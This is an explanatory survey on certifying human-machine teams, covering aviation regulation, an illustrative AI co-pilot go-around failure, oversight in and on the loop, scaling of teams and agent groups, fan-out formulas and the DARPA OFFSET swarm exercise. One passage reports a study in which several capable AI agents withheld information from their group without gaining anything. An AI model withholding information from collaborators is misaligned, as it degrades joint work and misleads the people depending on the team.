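# Certifying human-machine teams: scalability, trust and degrees of autonomy

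## What is a human-machine team, and what does it mean to certify one?

A human-machine team is at least one person and at least one machine that divide a task and depend on each other's actions. Any member that can decide and act, human or machine, is an agent. Examples of such teams are a pilot and an automated flight system that each handle part of a flight, a warehouse worker and the robots that bring her goods, and a clerk and an AI agent (a software agent built on an AI model) that drafts and sends the clerk's letters.

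In a human-machine team, the machine has to make some decisions of its own. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes a mobile robot that has no autonomy while a person steers it entirely by remote control. If the person sets only the destination and the robot plans the path, the two begin to share the work. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, likewise distinguishes teaming, a partnership toward a shared objective, from plain interaction through an interface.

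Certifying a human-machine team would mean that an independent body finds that the people and the machine, working together, meet set rules. Regulators seldom do this. They usually separately approve the machine, license the person, and audit the organisation that employs the person and runs the machine.

### Rules, standards and evidence

Fisher and colleagues define regulations as the rules, policies and laws that an acknowledged authority sets to ensure that systems are safe in design and operation. They define certification as an independent body's determination of whether a system conforms to those regulations, and describe this assessment as legal rather than scientific. A certificate is evidence only about what the rules cover, so if the rules leave out how a person and a machine work together, a valid certificate is no evidence that they do so well or badly.

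A standard is a document, usually written by an expert panel, that guides applicants in proving compliance. In civil aviation, the standard for airborne software is DO-178C, and following it is the main route to approval.

Applicants gather their evidence through verification, which checks that the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it serves its purpose where people will use it. Fisher and colleagues illustrate the difference with an automated air traffic control system that must keep the airspace free of conflicts between aircraft. A system that grounds every aircraft would meet this requirement but be useless. They want regulators to rule this out by stating how much traffic the system must handle and how long a flight may wait for clearance.

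A more basic difficulty with certifying a team is that the requirements for its human members are often unwritten, so a verifier can hardly check the team against them. Fisher and colleagues observe that engineers often under-specify what they expect of the pilot, driver or operator. They assume that a trained person will behave professionally, and no system requirement spells out what that involves.

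### A pilot and an AI co-pilot

Airliners today fly with two pilots. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) lists single-pilot aircraft among the future designs for which current development processes may not be adequate. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues built an experimental version of software that might replace the second pilot. It prepares the aircraft for take-off and landing and helps in selected contingencies, while the human pilot keeps final authority over decisions.

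Suppose an airline wanted to carry passengers this way. The aviation authority would have to approve the aircraft type with the co-pilot software installed. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) states that an aircraft with a standard airworthiness certificate must be certified again to incorporate AI. The designer must show that the equipment performs its intended function and that any failures have acceptable consequences. The authority would also license the pilot after testing their flying skill and their knowledge of the aircraft and the rules. Finally, it would approve the airline's procedures, including its manuals, training programme and crew duties.

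For example, an AI co-pilot might be flying an approach to a runway in gusting wind when its software detects that the approach has become unstable. It announces a go-around, the manoeuvre in which a crew abandons the landing and climbs away. The designers made the software hold its course until the pilot confirms, because she has final authority. But she learned to fly in two-person crews, where whoever is flying starts the climb, so she watches the instruments for the climb to begin. The airline's manual requires the crew to climb immediately after the call but doesn't specify who starts, so neither the pilot nor the software begins the climb for several seconds while the aircraft is close to the ground.

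The software met its specification, the pilot followed her training, and the airline's procedure was sound within its scope. Each approval could have been correct on its own, because the fault lay in how the parts fitted together. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of research workshops, that coordination between a system and its operator can itself add failures that threaten safety.

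With two human pilots, the pause would probably have been shorter. A first officer who calls for a go-around and sees nothing happen will repeat the call or reach for the throttles. Licensing tests may never have checked for that. Fisher and colleagues point out that licensing assumes many human abilities, such as common sense and self-preservation, and that regulators will need to assess these explicitly once software takes over the job. As an example, they describe an aircraft engine explosion that set off many seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely.

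Existing approvals also depend on each other. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) note in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* that testers usually check safety-critical software one component at a time and leave the interactions to later integrated tests. They also say that airworthiness certification relies heavily on the human pilot to handle whatever the tests did not cover. In the go-around, the case for the machine's safety therefore depends partly on the pilot stepping in, while the pilot's training assumes the machine will behave in a certain way.

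The FAA notes that its regulations and guidance already address automation and the role of the crew. A human-factors evaluation of the cockpit might well expose the fatal pause, but only if someone tested this situation with a pilot who had learned this airline's procedures.

CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project summary from the US Naval Postgraduate School, states that no method yet links the safety properties people want of a whole system to software requirements that engineers can verify, and that human-machine teams are a particular problem. This is a little too sweeping, because Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote formal requirements for both the operator and the software, and used them to verify safety requirements for the pair. Their result assumes that the operator behaves as the requirements state, and validation is needed to establish whether real pilots do.

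### What a certifier has to examine

Scalability is the extent to which a team stays safe and effective as it gains members or work. One pilot with one co-pilot is the smallest possible team. If the airline later moved the pilot to a ground station to supervise four aircraft, two go-around calls could arrive together, and nobody could predict the outcome from evidence gathered in the single cockpit. Topcu and colleagues stress that a safety argument is useful only in the context it was made for, including its assumptions about the environment and possible faults. For a team, that context has to include the supervision ratio, which is the number of machines for each person on duty to supervise or assist them. If the certificate omits this ratio, an operator may be tempted to raise it.

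Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a machine when the outcome is uncertain. Trustworthiness refers to the properties of the machine that would justify depending on it. Lyons and colleagues distinguish the two because either can change without the other. A pilot may rely on an unreliable system (which researchers call misuse) or refuse the help of a good one (disuse). So a certifier who has established that the co-pilot software is reliable still does not know whether pilots will rely on it at the right moments. In the go-around, the pilot was wrong about one thing the machine would do, although she did not trust it too much in general. A questionnaire asking how much she trusted it could easily have missed that mistake.

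The degree of autonomy is how far a machine decides and acts without a person, usually given as a level on a scale. Fisher and colleagues distinguish it from the scope of autonomy, the range of functions that the machine performs on its own. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner that crosses a room, avoids obstacles and schedules its cleaning around the household has a wider scope than one that only crosses the room and avoids obstacles. Designers may have to trade degree against scope, because a machine with more functions may need help with some of them. An AI co-pilot could tune radios without supervision and still need permission to abandon a landing, so a certifier would learn little from a single level for the whole machine. The degree of autonomy also affects what the person must do when something goes wrong. Lyons and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of automation studies in which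 performance fell most after a failure when the automation had been carrying out the actions itself.

### Oversight in the loop and on the loop

Human oversight means people monitoring, correcting, stopping or taking over from a machine. A person is "in the loop" when the machine needs that person's approval for each action. A person is "on the loop" when the machine acts without approval, but the person monitors it and can intervene. If the AI co-pilot proposes diverting to another airport and holds its course until the pilot agrees, she is in the loop. If it turns toward the other airport while she watches and can override it, she is on the loop.

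If the person does nothing, the action doesn't happen when she is in the loop, but it goes ahead when she is on the loop. The go-around failed because the designers had put the pilot in the loop and she believed she was on it. Either arrangement was reasonable, but she expected the aircraft to go around without her approval, so she did nothing and it kept descending.

A certifier therefore learns little from an assurance that a human is somewhere in the loop. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, makes the same point in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators. It asks for a clear and workable human role, covering training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery. It also suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones. The airline in the example would have had to answer that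 question for a gusty approach with only a few seconds to act.

### Teammate or tool?

Regulators and researchers disagree about whether words such as "team" and "co-pilot" suit a machine. Researchers who study people define a team as two or more people who interact dynamically, adaptively and interdependently toward a goal they value, each with a role, for a limited time. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023), a review, adopts this definition and criticises engineers for applying "human-machine team" to any collection of people and robots, whether or not its members depend on each other.

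Some researchers apply findings about human teams to human-machine teams. Chen and colleagues write that machines must act as effective teammates rather than tools, and they borrow the idea of a shared mental model, a common understanding of the task and of who does what. Lyons and colleagues want the human to be the machine's partner rather than its overseer, because a person will be unable to take on the machine's workload if it fails. If they are right, a safety case that relies on the pilot taking over is flawed.

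A certifier who takes this view would test the pilot and machine together, checking whether the pilot knows what the machine is trying to do, how it reached its recommendation and where its limits lie. Lyons and colleagues would establish this by making the machine's goals, awareness and limitations visible to its designers, testers and users, and then training people with it in scenarios of varying difficulty. They also think the machine may need to recognise a person's mistakes and challenge them, which would give the certifier another behaviour to check.

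The FAA takes the opposite view. In its roadmap, it tells developers to treat AI as an algorithm or computer, and states that AI "cannot be a copilot", though it can perform autopilot functions. The agency argues that talking about AI as a person obscures the fact that designers and developers are responsible for meeting requirements. It also argues that such talk encourages pilots to expect human-like behaviour from a system whose modes and malfunctions are notably different. The second reason seems stronger to me, and the go-around supports it, because the pilot mistakenly expected the software to behave as a colleague would.

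On this view, the certifier would start with the division of duties. The designer must specify people's responsibilities and the system's requirements, and the pilot must understand how the automation works and how it fails. The roadmap avoids any reference to trust in AI, so a score for the pilot's trust would be weak evidence.

Part of the disagreement is about vocabulary. Bhattacharyya and colleagues drew requirements for their software from crew resource management, the methods by which flight crews communicate and share work. The FAA says that AI cannot be part of crew resource management. But a rule that the software must repeat every command aloud is a requirement on the designer, even if the idea came from crew resource management. The European regulator, EASA, does use the language of teams. It introduced "human-AI teaming" in the second issue of its guidance on AI, for systems that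 take decisions automatically under human oversight. A draft third issue (EASA, 2026) extends the guidance to advanced automation, which "teaming" describes less well because the human may be remote or not present during the operation.

*Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* goes beyond vocabulary and bases its argument on vulnerability. A person can be hurt when a teammate fails, but a machine has nothing to lose, and reward and punishment mean nothing to it. Findings about trust between people may therefore not transfer to human-machine teams, because they come from relationships in which both sides had something at risk. The review still holds that machines will remain tools if designers ignore the social side.

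The same review describes an experiment by Walliser and colleagues that each camp could cite. Participants worked with either a human or an autonomous system, and the researchers told them to treat this partner as either a teammate or a tool. Those in the teammate condition sent significantly more messages about the task, and they sent as many to the machine as to the human. But they sent messages about performance, information and acknowledgement only to humans. The label therefore changed how people behaved, as the first camp would predict, but did not make them treat the machine as a person. The missing acknowledgements are the worrying result for a certifier, because acknowledging a call is one of the ordinary ways a crew settles who will act on it.

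Either kind of test could have caught the gap in the go-around procedure. A reviewer who checked the division of duties in both the airline's manual and the designer's specification would have found that no one was assigned to start the climb without a prompt. If the simulator scenarios had included an unstable approach, an examiner would have seen the pilot and the software do nothing.

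## Why does adding people and machines make a team harder to run and to test?

The pilot and her AI co-pilot had one working relationship, and a gap in it left an aircraft descending toward the ground. Adding people and machines to an organisation increases the number of links between members, the kinds of pairing among them, and the number of joint states the machines can be in. These three grow at very different rates.

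### Counting links, pairings and states

A link is a channel through which two agents can exchange information or orders. Each agent in a team of n could have a link with n − 1 others, and each link is shared by two agents, so the number of possible links is n(n − 1)/2. Tripling a team from 5 agents to 15 raises the number of possible links from 10 to 105, and a message can go astray on any of them.

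A tester can often treat similar links alike. In a warehouse with three workers and twelve identical carts, testing one worker with one cart may be enough to cover all 36 links between workers and carts. The tester then counts kinds of pairing instead of links. With k types of agent there are k(k + 1)/2 kinds, including pairs of the same type. Two types give 3 (worker with worker, worker with cart, cart with cart) and five types give 15. A thirteenth cart of the same model adds 15 possible links but no new kind of pairing. A forklift truck would also add 15 links, but the tester would have to find out how it behaves around workers and around carts.

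The number of joint states grows fastest as a team adds machines. A joint state is the combination of modes that all the machines are in at one moment. If each cart can be working, waiting, charging or faulty, two carts have 4 × 4 = 16 joint states, five have 1,024 and ten have 1,048,576. A tester who spent one minute on each would need about 17 hours for five carts and about two years, working day and night, for ten. This count leaves out the workers, whose states are harder to list, and the order in which the modes change.

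The total for ten carts falls to 286 combinations if it matters only how many carts are in each mode, and not which ones. But a tester would need to justify that assumption, because a faulty cart is more dangerous in the only fire exit than in an empty corner.

### How hierarchy and fixed roles help

Real teams use far fewer links than the formula allows. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) point out in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* that the formula counts potential relationships rather than messages sent. In the system of AI agents they designed, specialists communicate mainly with a central coordinator, so the number of links grows roughly in step with the number of agents. *Reasoning-Aware Prompt Orchestration* (2025) reports that, in tests of one coordination system with 10 to 1,000 AI agents, traffic grew with the square of the number of agents in the worst case, but usually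 only as n log n, which is slightly faster than the number of agents (n).

| Agents | Possible links | Links if all go through one agent | Joint states with four modes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 1,048,576 |
| 15 | 105 | 14 | 1,073,741,824 |

A hierarchy spreads the coordinator's work over several levels. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) recommends a design in which every person or machine reports to exactly one superior, so a team of 15 has 14 reporting lines, however many levels there are. If one person directs two coordinating machines that each direct six robots, she deals with two subordinates instead of 14.

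The same design gives each member an "authorised power", the range of actions it may take without asking its superior. Such limits remove joint states. If carts may enter a crossing only one at a time, a tester who has shown that the rule holds can skip every combination with two carts in the crossing. Fixed roles can also help by reducing the number of modes each machine has. Ten machines with three modes each have 59,049 combinations, about an eighteenth of the number for ten machines with four modes each.

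A coordinator reduces the number of links in a team, but it becomes a bottleneck, and its failure affects everyone. Fewer links also don't always mean less work. Wu and colleagues compared their system with MetaGPT, another framework that divides programming among AI agents. Their system delivered 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, but it used about four times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and took 136 seconds instead of 24.

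An organisation chart also omits some of the links between members. Two carts that never exchange a message can still collide. In the hierarchy described above, members on the same level share a database, so one wrong entry can mislead all of them. Software agents may find channels that their designers never intended, such as a file that several of them can edit. A certifier needs evidence that certain members cannot communicate before accepting a smaller test on that basis.

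### The work of giving orders

A supervisor's workload depends more on how many orders she must give than on the number of links. Michael Lewis and colleagues classify this effort by how fast it grows with the size of the problem, as computer scientists do with algorithms. Sycara and Lewis developed a taxonomy of human-robot tasks on this basis in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of a system for commanding military swarms, credits the idea to a 2006 paper by Lewis, Wang and Scerri, and describes command complexity as the number of decisions and actions an operator needs to complete a task.

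An operator's effort stays constant as the group grows if the whole group takes one order. "Search this field" is the same command for five drones or fifty, if software divides up the field. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, cites an experiment in which people directed robots in a foraging task by selecting groups of them or by placing beacons. The people's workload did not change significantly with the size of the swarm. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) argues for designing commands this way, so that an operator can state the same objective even after robots drop out or join.

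When machines work independently and each needs its own orders, the operator's effort is proportional to their number. For example, if delivery robots on separate streets each needed a remote supervisor's permission to cross, twice as many robots would send her twice as many requests. Fan-out, an estimate of how many machines one person can handle at once, fits this case best.

When a person must coordinate machines by hand, the effort grows faster than the number of machines. Suppose someone steers several robots pushing a heavy crate. Each push can turn the crate, so she has to correct the other robots, and every extra robot gives her more to correct after each move. *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction* (2019) reports a study in which ten people moved an object to a goal. They found steering up to four robots by hand more taxing than using an interface that also let them command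 the object itself. This supports the idea that manual coordination is taxing, but the study compared interfaces rather than group sizes, so it does not show how steeply the effort rises as robots are added.

The class of effort can change in the middle of a job. A supervisor on the ground might send four aircraft to another airport with a single order. If two of them then report unstable approaches, she has to deal with each separately, and if both climb away into the same airspace, she has to keep them apart. A certifier who saw only the single order would greatly underestimate her workload. She also has to understand what the machines are doing. According to the 2018 survey, people supervising semi-autonomous swarms spend considerable mental effort making sense of the information they receive. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* cites research in which mental load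 rose with both the size of the swarm and the complexity of the environment.

### What variety adds

In a team with several types of machine, the supervisor may have to learn a different interface for each. A red light might mean "stopped" on one screen and "needs help" on another. The machines also work at different speeds, so an order that arrives soon enough for a ground robot may be too late for a drone.

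A shared vocabulary can still cause confusion, because different machines may carry out the same command differently. An aircraft told to "hold" circles in a set pattern because it cannot stop in flight, while a ground robot stands still. A supervisor who sends the order to both may be surprised by what one of them does.

Differences in how machines fail are harder to spot, because each type may fail safely on its own. For example, a drone may be designed to fly back to its launch point and land if it loses its radio link, while a ground robot may be designed to stop where it is. If both lose their links and the robot stops on the launch point, the drone will hit it when landing. Testing either machine alone would not reveal this problem, nor would testing them together without cutting both links.

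AI agents from different suppliers have similar problems. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, expect future systems to combine independently developed agents with different information, privileges and tools. For example, one company's agent might draft a letter promising a refund just after another company's agent, which has access to the accounts, has frozen the payment.

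Variety also makes test results harder to combine. For example, an hour without a fault for a drone in the wind is not comparable to an hour without a fault for a cart on a flat floor. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, by Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018), found no agreed set of benchmark measures for such teams. They explain that common measures are hard to define because so much depends on the application and the number of agents.

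Twelve carts with the same software are easy to learn and need little testing, but they aren't always safer than a mixed fleet, because one faulty update can stop all of them at once. A mixed fleet might keep half its machines running, but a certifier would have more kinds of pairing to examine.

### What several supervisors add

An organisation with too many machines for one supervisor usually adds a second supervisor. Search-and-rescue teams already work this way. *Live Document*, a reference text on human-robot interaction, notes that two or more people with separate roles typically manage their robots, and that a drone usually has a pilot and a separate operator for its cameras and sensors.

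Two supervisors who can each command any of ten machines have 20 possible links to the machines and one to each other. If each takes charge of five, only 10 links to the machines remain. But then a supervisor with two emergencies cannot pass one to an idle colleague unless the organisation has a procedure for handing machines over. Dividing the work by function, as the drone crew does, leaves both people connected to the same machine.

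When two people direct the same drone, they can give it conflicting orders. The pilot might call it back because its battery is low while the sensor operator, who has seen what may be a survivor, tells it to circle. Software that follows the latest order would turn the drone around each time one of them repeats a command. A rule that the pilot's order prevails would resolve the conflict, and a tester could check it by having both people give conflicting orders at once.

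Handovers between shifts are another weak point. Chen and colleagues divide a shared mental model into a task model, which covers goals and processes, and a team model, which covers roles and expectations. A relief supervisor's screen may show that cart 7 is waiting, but it won't show that her colleague promised to keep it still while a worker clears a jam underneath. She has most of the task model but lacks the part of the team model that would stop her from restarting the cart.

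Responsibility can also become unclear. When two supervisors see the same alarm, each may assume that the other is handling it, just as the pilot assumed the co-pilot would start the climb, so adding a second supervisor may slow the response. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* would allow only one human team leader and would require that an enquiry can trace every decision and action to an identifiable person or role-holder. Any transfer of a task between members would need authority from the level above.

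Naming a leader gives investigators someone to ask, but the paper concedes that if software assigns the tasks, the leader no longer chooses which machine does what. If a machine also learns on the job, its behaviour may change without the levels above it knowing, and the paper considers confusion highly likely unless those levels have close feedback. Naming a leader therefore helps little unless she can see what the software has decided and has time to object.

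### Experiments with groups of AI agents

AI agents are the easiest members to add, because an operator can start another copy of a model in seconds. Researchers can therefore vary the size of a group of agents far more easily than they could with aircraft or crews. Most of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 leave people out, so they provide evidence only about the machine side of a team.

The broadest comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 260 configurations of nine models on six sets of tasks. It compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the other three, they debated as peers, answered to a coordinator, or did both. Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget.

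On financial analysis, groups with a coordinator scored 0.631 on average against 0.349 for a single agent, a gain of 80.8%. One agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings or assessed the effect on operations. On a planning task in Minecraft, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent would look up a recipe, move the materials into place and craft the object. In a group, one agent researched a recipe that any of them could look up instantly, another checked an inventory that all of them could see, and a third did the only necessary work. Groups also did slightly worse on software repairs. Across all the tasks, using a group made almost no difference on average.

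Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to reduce performance where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the 2026 journal version of the study, they call this threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. The caution is sensible because the study gave teams and single agents equal computation budgets, so each additional agent left less computation for the others. An operator who paid for more might see a different result.

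Part of the study varied the number of agents from one to nine. Groups built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller model, did best with seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, groups that debated as peers peaked earlier, and those with a coordinator gained little beyond five. Coordination took up much of the effort. A single agent needed 7.2 turns of reasoning on average, a group with a coordinator 27.7, and a group with both a coordinator and peer discussion 44.3. That last arrangement gave the agents more channels through which to misunderstand each other, and it had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who should do a task. Its failure rate was 12.4%, against 1.8% with a coordinator alone.

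In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested groups of one to eight copies of the same model, which took turns in a three-round discussion. With larger models, performance tended to rise and then fall as the group grew. Groups of small models did worse than a single copy. On logical reasoning, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the larger models, fell by about 27% when the group grew from one agent to eight. The total text processed rose with the square of the group's size, because each agent reads everything the others have written. Doubling the group therefore doubles both the number of readers and the length of the text.

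To check whether the models were simply struggling with longer conversations, Li and colleagues padded every discussion to the same length with neutral text. On abstract algebra, another large model's accuracy still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. The pattern is suggestive, but they used only 17 questions per subject, each asked three times, so the fall from four agents to eight amounts to four answers out of 51. The models were also already old by 2026.

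A group can cooperate less efficiently as it grows, even when its members lose nothing by helping each other. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports on AI agents in this situation. Doubling the group from 10 agents to 20 let most models complete more tasks in total, but the efficiency score fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for groups running Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for groups running o3-mini. The agents struggled to process requests and submit finished work in time. More capable models did not always cooperate better, as o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result while the less capable o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that had lacked the competence to cooperate, and small incentives to share helped models that had withheld information.

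Studies of AI coding agents show why the choice of measure matters. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. Wu and colleagues tested groups of one to 32 agents on eight web applications and found that tokens per agent were lowest in groups of around eight. This does not show that eight is the best size, because total tokens kept rising as they added agents, and this part of the study did not measure software quality.

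Larger groups can also need more human help. *Reasoning-Aware Prompt Orchestration* reports that, in the developers' own tests, the success rate fell from 0.95 with 10 agents to 0.84 with 1,000, and people occasionally had to break deadlocks. A certifier would want to know how often that happened, because those interventions add to the supervisor's workload.

Size can change what a group decides as well as how well it performs. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which randomly paired agents each choose one of two words and score points if they match. They simulated the largest groups using the models' measured choices. As groups grew, the outcome became more predictable, until every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. The size at which this happened ranged from two agents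 to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Groups did not always settle on the word their members preferred individually. Given "straight" and "gay", single Llama agents leaned toward "straight", but groups of six or more leaned toward "gay", so tests with five or fewer agents would have missed the reversal. The game is artificial, and Flint and colleagues say that the misalignment they study, a mismatch between individual and collective preferences, does not correspond directly to a conflict with human values.

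## How many machines can one person supervise?

A certificate for a human-machine team has to state a supervision ratio, and the applicant has to justify the number. Since the early 2000s, engineers have estimated this ratio with a simple formula called fan-out. The formula works reasonably well for an average hour but badly when many machines need help at once, as happened to a fleet of driverless taxis in San Francisco in December 2025.

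### Fan-out, neglect time and waiting time

Fan-out depends on two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine works acceptably unattended. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person takes to deal with it when it needs attention.

Suppose a delivery robot has a neglect time of 10 minutes and an interaction time of 2. Once its supervisor has dealt with it, she has 10 free minutes, enough to spend 2 minutes on each of five other robots. Counting the first robot, she can handle six:

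FO = NT/IT + 1 = 10/2 + 1 = 6

She attends to the first robot from minute 0 to minute 2 and to the sixth from minute 10 to minute 12, when the first needs her again.

Researchers usually credit the formula to Olsen and Goodrich, who published it in 2003. Some instead calculate fan-out by dividing "activity time" by interaction time. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone inspection with a mixed-reality display, defines activity time as the average interval between the interactions that each drone requires. For the delivery robot, that interval is 12 minutes if measured from the start of one interaction to the start of the next, which again gives a fan-out of six. If it is measured from the end of one interaction to the start of the next, it is 10 minutes and fan-out is five. A certifier comparing figures from two suppliers would need to know how each had measured the interval.

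*FleetScape* took its times from three preliminary studies. Manual control of a drone lasted about 33 seconds, and the researchers added 5 seconds for the pilot to take in the situation. Each drone needed some kind of attention about every 263 seconds. If every interaction had been manual, fan-out would have been about seven. The researchers used this estimate to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for the main study. This seems a sensible use of the formula, because it narrowed the search for the limit without replacing the experiment.

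A supervisor at the limit of her fan-out has no spare time. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) derives almost the same formula for one person giving demonstrations to a group of robot arms. There it gives the smallest acceptable number of arms, because the aim is to keep that person constantly busy. If a supervisor has to be free for emergencies, the same number is a maximum, and her fleet should be well below it.

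The formula also assumes that she turns to each robot the moment it needs her. Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automation, and her colleagues added waiting time (WT), the time that a machine spends waiting for her attention:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each robot waits 2 minutes, fan-out falls from 6 to 10/4 + 1 = 3.5, so the supervisor can supervise three robots instead of six.

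This version counts the wait as time the supervisor spends working. That is about right if she spends those 2 minutes working out what has happened to a robot she hasn't looked at for a while. It is too strict if the robot is only queueing, because she is busy with another robot whose interaction time the formula already counts. A fleet owner might still want the stricter number, since a waiting robot does no work.

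Waiting time also depends on fleet size, which the formula is supposed to determine. Suppose every robot after the first adds half a minute to the average wait. With three robots, the wait is 1 minute and fan-out is 4.3, so three are manageable. With four, the wait is 1.5 minutes and fan-out drops to 3.9, so four are slightly too many. A waiting time measured with two robots would have wrongly suggested that four were manageable. An applicant should therefore measure waiting time at the fleet size it wants to operate.

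### What the formula assumes

Fan-out treats the machines as similar. If they aren't, the supervisor can add up the share of her time that each one takes. A robot that needs her for 2 minutes in every 12 takes a sixth of her time. One that needs her for 6 minutes in every 12 takes half, which leaves time for three of the first kind. The sum still omits the effort of switching between unfamiliar screens and controls.

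It also treats the tasks as independent, so that trouble with one machine does not shorten the neglect time of another. A cart that breaks down in a narrow aisle violates this assumption, because the carts behind it soon need help too.

Steady demand is the least realistic of the assumptions. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one operator supervising ten robot arms would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. These figures suggest that she could supervise many more arms, but they are extrapolated from one arm, and the paper warns that such averages do not limit how many alerts arrive together or how long an arm waits. Ten arms that each need her for a minute an hour are easy to supervise if the minutes are spread out, but if all ten stop at once, the last one waits nine minutes.

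Experiments have found such limits. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study by Olsen and Wood in which people assigned goals to simulated robots searching an area. Adding robots brought diminishing returns after about eight. Olsen and Wood expected this number to depend heavily on the task, and the 2014 paper reports some tasks with no such plateau. Fan-out hardly limits the size of a group that takes a single order, because each extra robot adds little or no interaction time.

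### One commander and a hundred robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. Their evidence comes from the last field exercise of OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base. Small ground robots and drones searched the town for printed tags that stood for civilians, enemies, explosives and intelligence. The vehicles first gathered information, then looked for a high-value target, then tried to secure it. Some tags could "neutralise" a vehicle, which had to stop its task until a simulated medic revived it.

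The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and could not see the vehicles directly. He or she launched a mission plan that the team had prepared, then issued further orders, such as to survey a particular building. Software could choose suitable vehicles for each order, and every vehicle planned its own route. One person could direct so many vehicles because a single order could occupy many of them.

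Two people took turns as commander. Both had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017, so the results are weak evidence of how a newly trained operator would manage. The team recorded data in twelve shifts. Because of rain, four of them took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles.

The researchers estimated workload by combining five components: cognitive, speech, auditory, physical and visual. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise in the room. Neural networks turned these readings into an estimate every five seconds. A total of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload, when a person has so little to do that their attention may lapse. Neither commander was underloaded at any point.

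The estimates are numerous but rough. The headset had no eye tracker, so the visual component came from a computer model of one person supervising one aircraft. This is a serious weakness because the job consists largely of watching a display. The noise meter malfunctioned in every shift, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values from a plausible range. Speech data were also missing for several shifts. Stress seems to have raised the physical component even when the commander was hardly moving.

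Of the 12,181 estimates, 377 (3.1%) crossed the overload threshold. Adams and colleagues print 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the 11,804 estimates in the normal range instead of the total. The rate varied considerably. On 16 November, when official visitors were watching and the team was trying to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, 16.2% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were in overload. After the visitors left, the figure fell to 4.7%.

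The size of the swarm predicted overload poorly, as the counts for six of the shifts show.

| Shift in November 2021 | Real vehicles | Simulated vehicles | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00 | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 14th, 08:00 | about 90 | up to 118 | 0.5% |
| 16th, 10:00 | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17th, 12:00 | 81 (118 planned) | up to 125 | 6.1% |
| 18th, 10:00 | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 18th, 13:30, two commanders | 140 | 50 | 0% (one commander measured) |

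The same person commanded on the 11th and the 14th, and was overloaded far more often with 26 simulated vehicles than with about 90 real ones. The comparison is loose, partly because a model supplied the speech component on the 11th. But the longest overload of the exercise also suggests that overload depends on more than the number of vehicles. It lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds on the 17th, while the radio network was failing and the commander was trying to get orders through to vehicles that did not respond.

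The commanders' own accounts help to explain this. Both said that choosing individual vehicles by hand added to their workload. One described feeling "red lined" when he could not trust the software to allocate them. On some shifts he had to pick out the simulated drones one by one, because launching a real one by mistake might have hurt the safety crew. He also recalled giving orders when the positions on his display were at least half a minute out of date. These conditions belong in the certificate's operating envelope, the set of tasks, conditions and staffing for which the certificate holds, because a ratio that is safe with working radios and automatic allocation may be unsafe without them.

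*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) puts the team's entire fleet at 183 vehicles, but no single commander ran more than 100 real ones in any of the measured shifts. The totals above 100 included simulated vehicles, which could not block each other at take-off as the real ones did. The team meant to launch 118 real vehicles on the 17th, but the radio failures prevented it. The 140 vehicles on the afternoon of the 18th had two commanders.

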